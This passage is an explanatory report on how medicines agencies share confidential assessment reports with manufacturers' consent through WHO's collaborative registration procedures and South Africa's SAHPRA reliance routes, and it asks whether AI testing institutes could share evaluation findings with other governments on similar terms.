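# Sharing confidential assessment reports with company consent, from medicines to AI evaluations

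## Assessment reports, reliance and AI evaluation findings

An assessment report is a medicines agency's written evaluation of a product's quality, safety and efficacy, which the agency uses to decide whether to approve the product. Agencies with large scientific staffs, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write these reports after working through a company's data. Many other regulators lack the staff to do this for every product, so they shorten their own reviews by giving weight to another agency's report, a practice called reliance. The agency that wrote the report is the reference agency, and the one that uses it is the relying regulator. Because the full report contains manufacturing secrets, the relying regulator usually sees it only if the manufacturer agrees.

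Like medicines regulators, government institutes that test AI models hold detailed findings that other governments would like to read and that developers have reasons to keep confidential. Medicines regulators have shared assessment reports with company consent for years, so their arrangements are a natural place to look for a template.

### Inside a full report

The manufacturer of a once-daily tablet for high blood pressure might submit a dossier in the standard international format, the Common Technical Document. Reviewers at a reference agency would then write a report on it.

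The clinical part covers the trials. In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 patients took either the tablet or a placebo for six months. The tablet lowered blood pressure by nine points more than the placebo, but six patients on the tablet showed signs of liver injury, compared with one on the placebo. The reviewers report these figures and comment on how the company counted the patients who dropped out, whether six months is long enough, and how concerning the liver cases are.

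The quality part covers how the company makes the drug, including the steps of the synthesis, the temperature at each step, the supplier of the starting material, and the tests on each batch. If an impurity (an unwanted by-product) forms when one step runs too hot, and more of it builds up when the finished tablets sit in damp heat, the report gives the name of the impurity and the highest amount the agency will accept.

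The document then sets out the reviewers' doubts and the company's answers. The reviewers asked whether the drug had caused the six liver cases, and the company submitted the judgement of an outside panel, which found another cause for three of them. They also asked why the impurity had risen in one batch stored at 40°C, and the company switched the packaging from plastic to aluminium foil. The reviewers accepted both answers and asked for a further liver study after approval. This exchange may be the most useful part of the document for a second regulator, because it shows where the first one had doubts.

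*The role of assessment reports in enabling regulatory reliance* (2025), a position paper from IFPMA, the international federation of research-based drug companies, describes an assessment report as setting out the rationale and evidence behind the reference agency's decision. A relying regulator can build on the report without repeating the assessment.

### What the public version leaves out

Some agencies also publish a public assessment report after removing confidential material. They protect several kinds of material, for different reasons.

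Personal data is information about an identifiable person. In Europe, the EMA and the heads of the national medicines agencies have agreed on common rules, set out in HMA/EMA's *guidance document on the identification of personal data and commercially confidential information* (2024). Under these rules, agencies anonymise the details of trial participants and ordinary company staff, but generally disclose the names of people with a legal responsibility, such as a trial's principal investigator.

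European rules define commercially confidential information as information outside the public domain whose disclosure may undermine the economic interest or competitive position of its owner. The term "trade secret" is narrower and, in most legal systems, means information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The settings of a chemical process are the standard example. Under the principles of the EU's coordination group on health technology assessment, as reported by the trade news service RAPS, commercially confidential information includes trade secrets and a company's development plans, but not the methods and results of clinical trials.

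Applied to the quality part of the imagined tablet's report, the HMA/EMA rules give roughly the following division.

| Item in the full report | Treatment in the public version | Use to a relying regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of the finished tablet | Agency discloses it | Checking that the product on offer has the same formula |
| Structure of the active molecule | Agency discloses it | Identifying the drug |
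| General type of test for the impurity | Agency usually discloses it | Knowing that the reference agency looked |
| Exact test method and acceptance limit | Agency may mask it | Repeating the test on imported batches |
| Identity and amount of the impurity | Agency may mask it | Judging the effect of local heat and humidity |
| Reaction temperature and other process settings | Agency may mask it | Confirming that another factory makes the drug the same way |
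| Supplier of the starting material | Agency may mask it | Tracing a contaminated ingredient |

The company must explain how access to a given item could "specifically and actually" harm it, and the agency then decides.

A regulator's reviewers in a hot, humid country who read only the public version learn that the tablet keeps for two years and that the reference agency found the impurity levels acceptable. They do not learn what the impurity was or how close it came to the limit. They also cannot easily tell whether the tablets on offer, which may come from a different factory, are the ones the reference agency assessed. Regulators call this match sameness, and without it the foreign report describes a different product.

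### How much regulators need the missing parts

*Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* (Keyter, Salek and colleagues, 2020) compared the Australian, European, Canadian and American agencies' public reports on three new drugs, for diabetes, migraine and bladder cancer, with a standard template for recording a benefit-risk decision. None of the four agencies explicitly recorded how much weight it had given to each benefit and risk. The European Medicines Agency came closest, with a table of effects and a discussion of their importance. Health Canada's summary had no explicit benefit-risk assessment.

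The same paper includes a common complaint from users of public reports, that agencies redact too much and that readers struggle to find the key benefits and risks, the value judgements and the trade-offs between them. Keyter and colleagues did not measure this themselves but cite it as background from a 2013 study by Raynor and Bryant, which tested European report summaries on users.

Redaction may not be the only cause of this. If an agency has masked the impurity limit, it can restore it with the company's consent. But consent won't help if the reviewers never wrote down how they weighed six liver cases against the strokes that the tablet would prevent. Keyter and colleagues compared only public documents, so their results cannot show whether missing information was redacted or never recorded.

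Regulators mostly ask for the full text. For *Implementation of a Framework for an Abridged Review Using Good Reliance Practices* (2020), Keyter and several of the same colleagues asked six national regulators about this. Five said they needed unredacted reports for an abridged review, which is a shortened national review based mainly on the reference agency's report. Three could use redacted reports if the redaction was light and all the necessary information was there, so at least two gave both answers. The regulators also required the list of questions to the company, with its responses.

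*Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same view among South African assessors, who wanted the full cycle of unredacted reports to establish sameness. Some found public reports a helpful supplement, but the paper notes that these often lacked detail on how the agency had reached its decision.

There is also a reasonable case for relying mainly on public reports. *Reliance into Action* (Poulard, Ausborn, Allchurch and colleagues, 2025) presents an EMA focus group's advice that the public European report, together with the approval letter and a certificate of good manufacturing practice, gives a good basis for informed reliance. IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post-approval changes* (2025) recommends the public report as the primary source.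 A non-public report could be used if no public one exists or the relying regulator finds it insufficient, and the final report of a single agency should then be enough. That last recommendation fits poorly with the regulators' wish for the whole exchange of questions and answers.

IFPMA's members own the confidential information, so its view that regulators need little of it calls for some caution. The focus group's advice is harder to dismiss, but it concerns European reports, which were the fullest of the four on benefits and risks in the comparison by Keyter and colleagues. It may well not apply to the Canadian summary. On the other hand, the regulators said in their answers what they want. None of these studies tested whether a regulator with only the public report makes worse decisions.

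Access seems to affect whom regulators rely on. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (2025) partly attributes the EMA's position as the main reliance partner to the difficulty of obtaining unredacted reports from the FDA. *Pandemic Best Regulatory Practices*, written in the first year of Covid-19, goes furthest, proposing that companies agree to full sharing by default. It argues that redacting trade secrets takes time and leaves the receiving agency with so little information that it has to repeat the assessment.

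### The word "unredacted"

People do not agree on what an "unredacted" report is, although all these requests assume they do. IFPMA's *Assessment reports* (2019) states that no single definition fits everywhere, because laws and practices differ between agencies, and that the federation's members had encountered assumptions and misunderstandings about what an agency can provide and how much it redacts. One agency may call a report unredacted if it keeps every commercial detail but masks staff names, while another may use the word for a report that leaves out the secrets of an outside supplier who did not consent to sharing them.

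Opinions also differ on what counts as confidential. Commenting on the draft European rules, the European industry federation EFPIA (2024) said that companies regard any information related to the manufacturing process as confidential, including analytical methods and the formulation. The independent French drug bulletin Prescrire (2025) argued that impurities, product degradation and "innovative" analytical methods should not be open to redaction. The final HMA/EMA text gave neither side what it wanted, since it makes the qualitative composition of the finished product public but allows details of impurities to stay secret.

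Even EU bodies differ on what counts as confidential. The coordination group on health technology assessment lists "structures" among its examples of confidential information, whereas HMA/EMA treat the structure of an active substance as public. The HMA/EMA rules cover only finished approval procedures, which may explain some of the difference.

In practice, an unredacted report is the full report, including commercial secrets. Both the company that consents to sharing it and the regulator that receives it still need to know what the agency will mask.

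### Who answers for the decision

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines reliance as a regulator giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessments when making its own decision. Under this definition, which IFPMA reproduces, the relying regulator remains independent, responsible and accountable for its decisions. Recognition goes further, in that the regulator accepts the other authority's decision itself.

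Responsibility stays with the national agency partly for legal reasons. National law requires that agency to protect the people of its country, and the reference agency has no duty to them. The reference agency also weighed the tablet's benefits and risks for its own patients, with their other illnesses and medicines, in its own climate, so a second regulator can accept every figure in the report and still reach a different conclusion. South African reviewers often did. Danks and colleagues found that, of 50 new medicines for which the reviewers had a foreign clinical report, 37 ended up with contraindications (circumstances in which a patient must not take the drug) that were absent from the reference agency's label. They attributed this to the reviewers' conservative attitude, perhaps to limited trust in reliance, and to possible differences in the South African population.

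A regulator that must answer for its decision needs to check the reasons behind another agency's verdict, not just the verdict itself. Those reasons are in confidential assessment reports, which is why company consent matters so much in the medicines system. WHO runs procedures in which manufacturers consent to having reports shared, and South Africa expects applicants to include the reference agency's report with their applications.

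### The layers of an AI evaluation finding

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026. They test, for example, whether a model can break into computer systems or give real help to someone who wants to build a weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. Most governments have no such body. Setting one up takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and some tests require permissions that only the developer can grant, such as access to a version of the model without its safeguards.

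Suppose an institute tests a new model's skill at cyberattacks. The results have four layers. The first is the main finding that the model can carry out some attacks that would take a skilled person a day, and that its safeguards stop most attempts at misuse. The second is the method and scores. The model solved 24 of 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each, a given set of software tools and a fixed computing budget. The third is the transcripts, which record step by step what the model wrote and did. The fourth is exploitable weaknesses, such as the exact wording that gets a harmful request past the safeguards.

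A government that cannot run such tests would have good reason to want more than the headline result. A model that completed 24 of 60 tasks might complete 40 with a larger budget, and only a description of the method would show whether the institute tried one. If the testers wrote all their requests in English, the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work in Swahili or Portuguese, much as a stability test in a mild climate is weak evidence of how a medicine will keep in the tropics. As with medicines, the government would also want to know whether the product tested is the same as the one available locally, because developers update their models and may offer different versions or safeguards in different countries. The transcripts could show whether the model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because a tool had crashed.

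The deeper layers are also more dangerous to share. HMA/EMA define commercial confidentiality by the harm to the owner of the information. That definition would fit a developer's unpublished training methods, but it fits a working method for defeating safeguards poorly, because a leak could also harm anyone against whom the model is misused. Some of the confidential information, such as test questions, belongs to the institute. If the questions leak, developers can train on them and later scores mean less. A developer's consent would not settle whether the institute should release such information.

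The roles still match fairly well. The AI developer corresponds to the manufacturer, since it owns most of the secrets. The institute corresponds to the reference agency, and a government that receives the findings and makes its own decision about the model corresponds to the relying regulator. The institute and the reference agency match least closely, because the agency's final report supports a formal decision to approve or refuse a product, while an institute's findings need not lead to any decision. The developer's home government may also have its own view on what leaves the country, whatever the developer has signed.

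Would AI developers let government testing institutes pass detailed findings to other governments, and on what terms of confidentiality?

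## How the WHO procedures obtain consent and bind recipients

Since 2012, medicines companies have used WHO forms to consent to the sharing of confidential assessment reports on their products. WHO runs two versions of its Collaborative Registration Procedure. In both, a company lets national regulators read a full assessment report, and the regulators agree to decide quickly whether to register the product, meaning to approve it for sale in their country. The report comes from WHO in the first version and from a reference agency such as the EMA in the second. WHO's *CRP Overview* (2020) presents the arrangement as an exchange of confidential information for faster registration.

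### Reports that WHO wrote

WHO assesses some medicines and vaccines so that United Nations agencies know which are acceptable to buy, a process it calls prequalification. A company with a prequalified product still needs approval from the regulator of each country where it wants to sell it. In June 2012 WHO began a pilot in which it shared its assessment reports with those regulators. It set out the later rules in Annex 8 of Technical Report Series No. 996 (WHO, 2016).

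Suppose an Indian company makes a prequalified HIV tablet and wants to sell it in Kenya. Kenya's regulator must first join the procedure by signing a participation agreement and naming up to three focal points, the staff who will receive the documents. Each focal point signs a personal undertaking that still applies after they leave the regulator. WHO then gives the focal points a secret code for a restricted-access website, and their access ends when they leave or someone replaces them.

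The company sends Kenya's regulator its application and an expression of interest. On that form it asks the regulator to use the procedure, confirms that the tablet is the same as the one WHO prequalified, and lists any minor differences, such as another brand name. It sends WHO a copy, along with a signed consent form that allows WHO to give the Kenyan regulator the full assessment and inspection reports and any laboratory results, and to discuss them freely. The consent also covers WHO's assessments of later changes to the tablet and details of any future action WHO takes over the product.

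WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* requires a separate consent form for each country, so a company can leave out a country whose regulator it distrusts. The company cannot negotiate the wording, because WHO accepts the form only if its content is unchanged.

If the regulator agrees to handle the application this way, WHO posts the reports on the website within 30 days of receiving the consent form. Only the focal points can log in, but they may pass documents to colleagues who need them for the assessment and have accepted equally strict duties of confidentiality. The regulator can reach a different conclusion from WHO's, but must report the difference and give its reasons. The company can leave the procedure at any time by writing to WHO and the regulators.

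The consent covers only data that the company or WHO owns. A tablet's manufacturer often buys the active ingredient from another firm, which describes the ingredient's production in a two-part file. The tablet's manufacturer sees the open part, but only regulators receive the closed part, which contains the most sensitive details of the synthesis. WHO shares information from the closed part only if the ingredient's supplier also agrees. WHO nevertheless called the shared reports "unredacted" in slides from 2020.

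### Two permissions for another agency's report

WHO prequalifies some products largely on the basis of a reference agency's approval, so it has no full report of its own to share for them. Many other medicines never go through prequalification. The second version covers medicines and vaccines that a reference agency has approved. WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018), Annex 11 to number 1010 of the same series, contains the rules for this version.

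The agency owns the report, but much of the information in it belongs to the company. Some laws let an agency share company secrets without asking the company, but WHO's procedure relies on permission from both, and WHO drafted a model letter for each.

In the first letter, Appendix 3A, the company authorises the reference agency to share information about one product with a named contact at each relying regulator and at WHO, solely for the purpose of the procedure. The agency may share all available data on quality, animal and laboratory studies and clinical trials, everything about inspections and the assessment, and any other document that the regulator or WHO reasonably requests. It may provide all this "without deleting confidential, commercial or financial, or trade secret information". For the blood-pressure tablet in the earlier example, that would include the reaction temperature,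 the impurity limit and, if the supplier did not object, the source of the starting material.

The company also agrees to hold the agency harmless for any injury that the sharing causes. If a rival learned the reaction temperature through a leak at a relying regulator, the company could not expect the reference agency to pay for the damage. The promise covers only sharing under the letter's terms, so an agency that sent the report to a country the letter did not name would presumably lose this protection. A reference agency gains little from another country's approval of the tablet, so it would have good reason to refuse to share the report if it also had to carry the legal risk.

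In Appendix 3B, the company asks the reference agency for the second permission, to share the agency's own non-public documents, such as assessment reports and final inspection reports, with the regulators and WHO. The request is paired with the agency's reply. Companies need to check which letter they are signing, because WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities*, a web page with instructions for applicants, swaps the labels 3A and 3B.

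Unlike the consent form in the first version, these letters are only models. WHO leaves each company and agency to agree on the details of consent. This lets them adapt the consent to national law, but it also lets them agree on narrower consent than in the model letters.

### The European Medicines Agency's "no objection" statement

The EMA gives permission through a "no objection" statement. As WHO described the practice in 2018, the agency does not object when a company uses the EMA's final assessment and inspection reports to support applications in other countries. The company must request the statement and name every regulator that will receive the reports. The EMA normally issues it within 10 days. If the company shares the documents itself, personal information must first be removed.

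A statement of this kind requires little work from the agency, which does not have to review the report again or decide whether each recipient should see it. This fits WHO's aim of minimizing reference agencies' work. The EMA was also willing to confirm that a document was genuine or explain its scientific reasoning, but expected such requests to be exceptional. It wanted requests for explanation to come from WHO or the regulator, not from the company.

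Under the 2018 rules, companies delivered the reports to regulators, and a regulator that doubted whether a report was genuine could ask the reference agency to confirm it. The route has since changed somewhat. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*, a November 2025 slide deck by WHO technical officer Santos, describes WHO as receiving the unredacted reports from the reference agency and the applicant and passing them to regulators through a secure platform. EMA's *WHO collaborative procedure for registering medicines through reliance* describes the same route and still directs companies to both letters. A regulator that gets the report through WHO has less reason to worry that the applicant has altered it.

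The reports come with a quality information summary, which helps regulators confirm that a product is the same one the reference agency approved. The company fills in the tablet's main quality characteristics, and the reference agency checks that they match what it approved. WHO counts two products as the same only if they share the same formula, manufacturing sites, specifications and essential product information. A second factory, even one in good standing, does not qualify unless the reference agency approved it for that product. During its pilot, WHO found that a simpler summary lacked some of the data regulators needed to confirm sameness, so it extended the template.

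### What the relying regulator promises

A participation agreement, nearly identical in the two versions, binds the regulator. It begins by allowing the regulator to use the information only to assess and register the product in its own country and to carry out any steps needed after registration. If Kenya's regulator held the full report on the blood-pressure tablet, it could not use the synthesis details to help a local firm copy the drug.

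Inside the regulator, only people who need the information for that purpose may see it. They must have accepted confidentiality undertakings at least as strict as the regulator's own, and the second version also mentions undertakings for outside experts. The clause allows little onward sharing. A neighbouring country's regulator, for example, does not need the report for a Kenyan registration, so it would have to obtain it through the company's consent for its own country.

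The duty of confidentiality continues after the work is complete, and the agreement sets no end date. The duty does not apply to information that was already public or became public through no fault of the regulator, but the regulator must be able to show this clearly.

A third exception covers disclosure that the law requires, for instance under a court order or a freedom of information act. The regulator must immediately notify the company in writing, as well as WHO in the first version or the reference agency in the second, and give them an adequate opportunity to object or to ask for confidential treatment. Even if they object, the regulator may disclose the information if national law leaves it no choice.

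Once the purpose is complete, the regulator must stop using the information and promptly destroy it, apart from copies kept under its established archiving rules. The first version of the agreement also states that archived copies remain confidential. The purpose counts as complete if the company leaves the procedure for that product or the product loses its national registration. It also counts as complete if WHO removes the product from its prequalified list (first version) or the reference agency no longer authorises it (second version).

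This last clause could stop a regulator from using a report when it needs it. Suppose the EMA withdrew the blood-pressure tablet because more patients had suffered liver injury. Kenya's regulator would want to reread what the report said about the six original cases, perhaps while deciding whether to withdraw the tablet too. Read literally, the agreement would require it to stop using the report at that point. A company could cause the same result by leaving the procedure. The archive exception preserves the document but does not clearly restore the right to use it.

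The agreements provide few means of enforcement. Under the first version, disputes that the parties cannot settle go to arbitration, and WHO keeps its legal immunities. The second version's agreement has no clause on disputes, and neither agreement sets a penalty for a breach. The company signs neither agreement, so it is not obvious that it could bring its own claim. If a country breaches the agreement, the company's practical remedy is to withhold consent for that country next time.

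In the second version, WHO makes a separate confidentiality promise to the company. Under the model agreement in Appendix 8, this duty lasts five years from the date of disclosure. That is shorter than the promise each regulator makes, which is a disadvantage for a company whose manufacturing process stays valuable for 20 years. WHO may also share the information with regulators in its member states that are working with it on the procedure, if they accept similar obligations.

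### How WHO tests whether a regulator can keep a secret

WHO relies on the regulator's own assurance. In the participation agreement, the regulator "warrants and represents that it has adequate procedures in place" to meet its obligations. Neither annex sets a security standard for the regulator's computers or filing rooms, or provides for an inspection before the regulator joins.

WHO grades whole regulatory systems on a maturity scale, where level 3 means stable and well-functioning, but a regulator does not need that grade to take part in the procedures. According to WHO's annual report for 2025, *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), only nine African countries had reached level 3 for medicines by the end of that year, while about 40 were taking part. The list of participants also includes two authorities in Yemen, one in Sana'a and one in Aden.

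The procedures limit what a careless regulator could leak, rather than testing regulators before admitting them. A regulator receives reports only on products that a company has chosen to register there, and in the first version only a few named people can log in. WHO can leave much of the judgement about which countries to trust to the company, because the company would bear most of the loss if a trade secret leaked. This reasoning would not apply to a leaked method for defeating an AI model's safeguards, since much of the loss would fall on others.

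It is hard to tell how well the warranty works. Companies have continued to sign, which suggests that leaks have not been common or damaging enough to deter them, but this is weak evidence because a company might never find out that a competitor had read its report.

### Masked text and declared gaps

Despite the broad wording of Appendix 3A, the report may arrive with gaps, because the company's letter authorises the agency to leave trade secrets in but does not oblige it to. Data may be masked because of the EMA's condition on personal information, or because they belong to a third party, such as the supplier of the active ingredient, who has not agreed to share them. Other reasons are possible, as the participation agreement allows for data hidden "for whatever reason".

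As a safeguard, the nature and scope of any missing data must be clear to the relying regulator. In a further model letter (Appendix 7), the company either certifies that the reports are complete, as the reference agency issued them, or states what kind of data is missing, how much, and why.

For the blood-pressure tablet, the company might declare that the report omits two inspectors' names because they are personal information, and one step of the synthesis because the ingredient's supplier did not consent to sharing it. The Kenyan reviewers could ignore the missing names and ask the supplier about the missing step. Without the declaration, they might see no mention of a certain impurity in the report and conclude that there was none.

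This doesn't fully settle the earlier disagreement over the word "unredacted", but a regulator with a list of the gaps depends much less on that word.

### The timetable

The 2018 annex sets a limit for each step of the second version. In calendar days, they add up as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide the reports and check the quality summary | Reference agency | 30 days from the company's request | 30 |
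| Submit the application | Company | 90 days from receiving the documents | 120 |
| Accept or decline to use the procedure | Relying regulator | 30 days | 150 |
| Decide on registration | Relying regulator | 90 days from acceptance | 240 |

The whole process should thus take no more than 240 days, or about eight months, including the EMA's 10 days for the no-objection statement, which fall within the first step. The limit excludes clock stops, which are periods when the regulator is waiting for the company. If the Kenyan reviewers asked for stability data at higher humidity and the company took 45 days to reply, the decision could come on day 285 and still be on time.

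WHO now states the final limit as 90 working days, or about 126 calendar days, which brings the maximum to roughly 276 days. That is about five weeks longer than if the limit were 90 calendar days, which matters to companies planning a launch and to anyone comparing the procedure's results with its target.

The first version has a shorter timetable because WHO already holds the reports. WHO provides them within 30 days of the company's consent, and the regulator then has up to 90 days to decide. WHO normally expects a decision within 60 days but allows the longer limit for regulators whose committees meet on fixed dates.

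These time limits are commitments, and a product is not automatically approved when one passes. A late regulator has to explain the delay, and in the first version WHO may raise it with the head of the agency. If the company causes the delay, the regulator can move the application to its ordinary process, with ordinary waiting times. The company therefore has more to lose from a delay than the regulator does.

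### Duties after approval

The WHO procedures continue after registration because an assessment report describes a product as it was when assessed. If the company later moves production of the tablet to another factory, the report that Kenya relied on no longer describes what Kenyan patients are taking.

In the second version, the company must send each relying regulator any relevant change within 30 days of the reference agency's approval, with the same data and any new assessment report. The regulator then has 30 days to decide. A change is relevant if it could affect quality, safety or efficacy in the receiving country, so the company need not report an additional factory that supplies only Europe.

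The manufacturer must also tell the regulators if the reference agency finds that a factory does not meet manufacturing standards, suspends or withdraws the product, or no longer authorises it. WHO lists this among manufacturers' primary obligations. The weakness is that regulators depend on the company to report problems with its own product. If the company is slow, they may learn of a problem from a public announcement by the reference agency, but the procedure does not require the agency to write to each country.

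WHO plays a larger part in the first version. The company must still submit changes within 30 days of WHO's acceptance, but WHO tells the regulators through the restricted website when it suspends a product or removes it from the prequalified list, or when the manufacturer withdraws it. A regulator that cancels or suspends a registration must inform WHO, promptly if the reason is quality, safety or efficacy and within 30 days otherwise. WHO then alerts the other participating regulators that have registered the product, so Kenya's regulator can learn of a problem first found in Zambia even if the company doesn't report it.

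WHO also publishes a list of registrations under the first version. If a national version of a product becomes so different from the prequalified one that they are no longer the same product, WHO removes that registration from the list and publishes the reason.

### How much companies and regulators use the procedures

By December 2025, 69 national regulators had joined the first version for medicines and vaccines, and 68 had joined the second. The Caribbean Community, a regional bloc, took part in both. WHO counted 198 new registrations during 2025 and 1,712 since the start. These totals include diagnostic tests and products that control disease-carrying insects, for which WHO runs parallel procedures. In 2025, medicines and vaccines accounted for 115 new registrations under the first version and 41 under the second.

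The second version has fewer registrations, perhaps partly because it needs a second permission. Another reason is that the first version deals mostly with generic products that United Nations agencies want to buy, whereas more of the second version's products are new and take longer to assess. The second version has still grown. *WHO collaborative registration procedure using stringent regulatory authorities medicine evaluation* (2022) reported 59 approvals of 16 medicines in 23 countries since 2015. By October 2025, Santos put the cumulative number of registrations at 243.

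Registration has not become steadily faster. The median time to registration in the second version was 110 working days in 2021, 76 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 111 in 2025. These figures include the time companies took to answer questions, so they do not show that regulators missed the 90-day limit. Santos also reports that most regulators say the procedure saves 180 days compared with their ordinary national process. This saving is self-reported, and a comparison of similar products on both routes would be stronger evidence.

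Some registrations take much less time than the median, and the shortest that Santos reports took five working days. Lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug made by the American company Gilead, is a recent example of fast registration. The EMA assessed it under a special scheme for medicines intended for use outside the European Union. Zambia then approved it on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe later approved it after 18. Botswana, Malawi, Rwanda and Tanzania also approved it quickly that year.

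The twelve days cover only the last step. The EMA, WHO and the company had begun planning in 2024, and the EMA's scheme allows experts from the countries concerned to take part in its assessment. South Africa is a member of the procedure but also has its own abridged review. It received a separate application in March 2025, while the EMA was still assessing the drug, and approved the drug at the end of October, a few days before Zambia did. For a regulator with enough staff, starting early can evidently matter as much as having the finished report.

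Fewer reference agencies take part. Santos lists eight: the EMA, the British, Swiss and Australian agencies, and the national agencies of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The FDA is not on the list, although it meets WHO's definition of a stringent regulatory authority, the older term for a reference agency. Any such authority can join if it is able to share its reports. A manufacturer's consent is therefore of limited use if the agency that wrote the report does not take part.

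### The missing record of refusals

WHO's figures count completed registrations, so they do not show how often manufacturers refuse consent. A company that objects to sharing has no need to refuse, because it can apply through the ordinary national route or not apply at all. The lack of known refusals is therefore poor evidence that companies are happy to share.

The 16 medicines in the 2022 study had on average fewer than four approvals each, so companies were using the procedure in only a few of the countries open to them. This may be an indirect sign of concern about secrecy, but a small market, a high fee or a disease that is rare in the country would produce the same pattern.

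For new medicines, WHO generally lets companies submit summaries of their clinical and animal studies instead of the full study reports, which regulators can still request. WHO said this was partly because manufacturers would find the process more acceptable if it spread less of their sensitive commercial information.

In return for consenting, companies can use one dossier in several countries, expect a decision within a set time, and often avoid a new inspection of their factories. They need each country's approval to sell there whether or not they consent. Their consent is therefore better evidence of what companies will share when a regulator controls access to the market than of what they would share without that incentive.

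### Newer WHO texts

The 2016 annex excluded products that WHO had prequalified based on a reference agency's approval. WHO's *Procedure to enable national registration of products prequalified based on SRA approval* (2025) opens the first version to these products. WHO planned to pilot the change before applying it more widely.

In April 2025 WHO also published good-practice guidance for regulators that run the procedures (ECA Academy, *WHO: TRS 1060 regulatory Guidelines published*). The guidance updates a 2019 text and does not replace the two annexes. *WHO consults on collaborative registration procedures guideline* (Eglovitch, 2024) described the draft as a response to regulators who wanted more diagrams and less narration. Among other things, WHO advised regulators to check factory standards using existing inspection reports instead of repeating the visit.

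WHO may replace the annexes themselves. In June 2026 it published two drafts for public consultation, with titles that match the two versions of the procedure. GMP Platform's *《更新》【参考】 WHO/パブコメ用作業文書4点* (2026), a notice on a Japanese trade site, lists both. The second draft refers to "WHO-listed authorities", a category that is replacing "stringent regulatory authorities" and depends on an evaluation of each agency's performance. By the end of 2025 the category covered 41 authorities in 38 countries, including Indonesia. If WHO adopts this draft, more agencies could supply reports, but a company would still need permission from the agency that wrote the report it wanted to share.

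## South Africa's abridged review and the company's duty to supply the report

In the WHO procedures, a company's main task is to permit others to share the report. But South Africa's medicines regulator usually requires a company that wants a shorter review to obtain the reference agency's full report and submit it.

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) inherited a backlog of about 16,000 applications from its predecessor when it opened in February 2018. The predecessor had reviewed every application in full, and its median time to approve a medicine in 2017 was 1,141 days, according to Danks and colleagues. SAHPRA introduced abridged reviews in 2019, partly to clear the backlog.

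### The three routes

SAHPRA's *Reliance Guideline* (2024) describes three shorter routes: abridged review, verified review and recognition. In a verified review, assessors mostly check the application against information that SAHPRA or a reference agency has already approved. Recognition would require an agreement between SAHPRA and the reference agency, and SAHPRA had made none by August 2025, according to *How Could More Efficient Use of Reliance Improve Access*, a column by Gray, a lecturer at the University of KwaZulu-Natal.

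SAHPRA reviews the clinical and quality parts of an application separately. The two parts can follow different routes, and SAHPRA can even rely on a different agency for each, so a company that has the reports for only one part may still get an abridged review of that part.

| Route | Part | Typical product | Full foreign report needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abridged | Clinical | New active ingredient approved by a reference agency | Yes |
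| Abridged | Quality | Generic registered by a reference agency | Yes |
| Verified | Clinical | Generic of an ingredient already registered in South Africa | No, assessors compare the product information |
| Verified | Quality | New active ingredient registered by a reference agency | Yes, as a fallback for the assessors |
| Recognition | Both | Product covered by a recognition agreement | Not settled, as SAHPRA has yet to publish a framework |

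The blood-pressure tablet from the earlier examples would get an abridged clinical review and a verified quality review, and both would require the full report. Somewhat surprisingly, under the guideline a new drug gets a lighter quality review than a generic.

SAHPRA accepts approvals from the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, among others. For a product approved through the EMA, its definition of a full report includes the separate quality, animal and clinical reports from days 80 and 150 of the European procedure, the joint report from day 180, both lists of questions, and the final report. SAHPRA does not accept public assessment reports, whereas IFPMA would have regulators start with the public version.

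The guideline is not entirely consistent about whether applicants must supply assessment reports. Its list of clinical documents includes them "if available", but according to its general section, an application without them will most likely go to full review.

### From a letter of access to direct supply

In its *Reliance Guideline* (2021), SAHPRA already preferred to receive reports from the applicant, but an applicant without the unredacted reports could instead include a letter of access allowing SAHPRA to request them from the reference agency. The company that held the foreign approval, or the firm that had sold the applicant the dossier, also had to sign. The letter worked much like WHO's consent letters, except that SAHPRA did not guarantee that it would obtain the reports.

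Under the 2024 guideline, applicants must obtain the full reports from the company that holds the foreign approval, and SAHPRA will generally not fetch them itself. That company can also email the reports directly to SAHPRA, quoting the application number. This should help when the South African applicant is only a distributor, because the manufacturer can show the regulator how it makes the drug without revealing this to the distributor.

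There are two exceptions. In the WHO procedures, reports can still reach SAHPRA through WHO. For a product approved by the FDA, the holder of that approval must provide a letter confirming that it legally owns the confidential information and wishes to share it with SAHPRA. The ban on SAHPRA seeking reports itself does not cover these applications, so the company's role is closer to giving consent than to supplying the report.

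The 2024 text also mostly replaces "unredacted" with "full". This may be sensible, since there is little agreement on what "unredacted" means, but the guideline does not specify how much an agency may mask before a report is no longer full. It also does not set confidentiality terms like those in WHO's participation agreements, so a company that sends its report to SAHPRA would have to look to South African law or a separate agreement for limits on how the report is used.

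Some details of the May 2024 terms may have changed. SAHPRA's online list, *General ECTD human medicines guidelines*, gives version 7 of the reliance guideline, dated 9 June 2026, as current. It followed version 5, dated August 2025, and version 6, SAHPRA's *Reliance Guideline* (2025), issued that December. Any of these could have changed the exceptions or the deadline for reports. The basic arrangement still seems to apply, because SAHPRA's *Screening Report Template for New Medicine Applications for Registration* (2026), from August, has applicants justify their proposed route and link to the reports on which SAHPRA would rely. The form has boxes for full, abridged, verified and collaborative review, but none for recognition.

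### Two applicants and a three-month limit

Under the 2024 guideline, SAHPRA reviews an application in full if it has requested full reports and not received them within three months. The guideline refers to reports received from the reference agency, although the applicant normally has to obtain them. The 2021 section on assessment reports also made full review the default but set no deadline.

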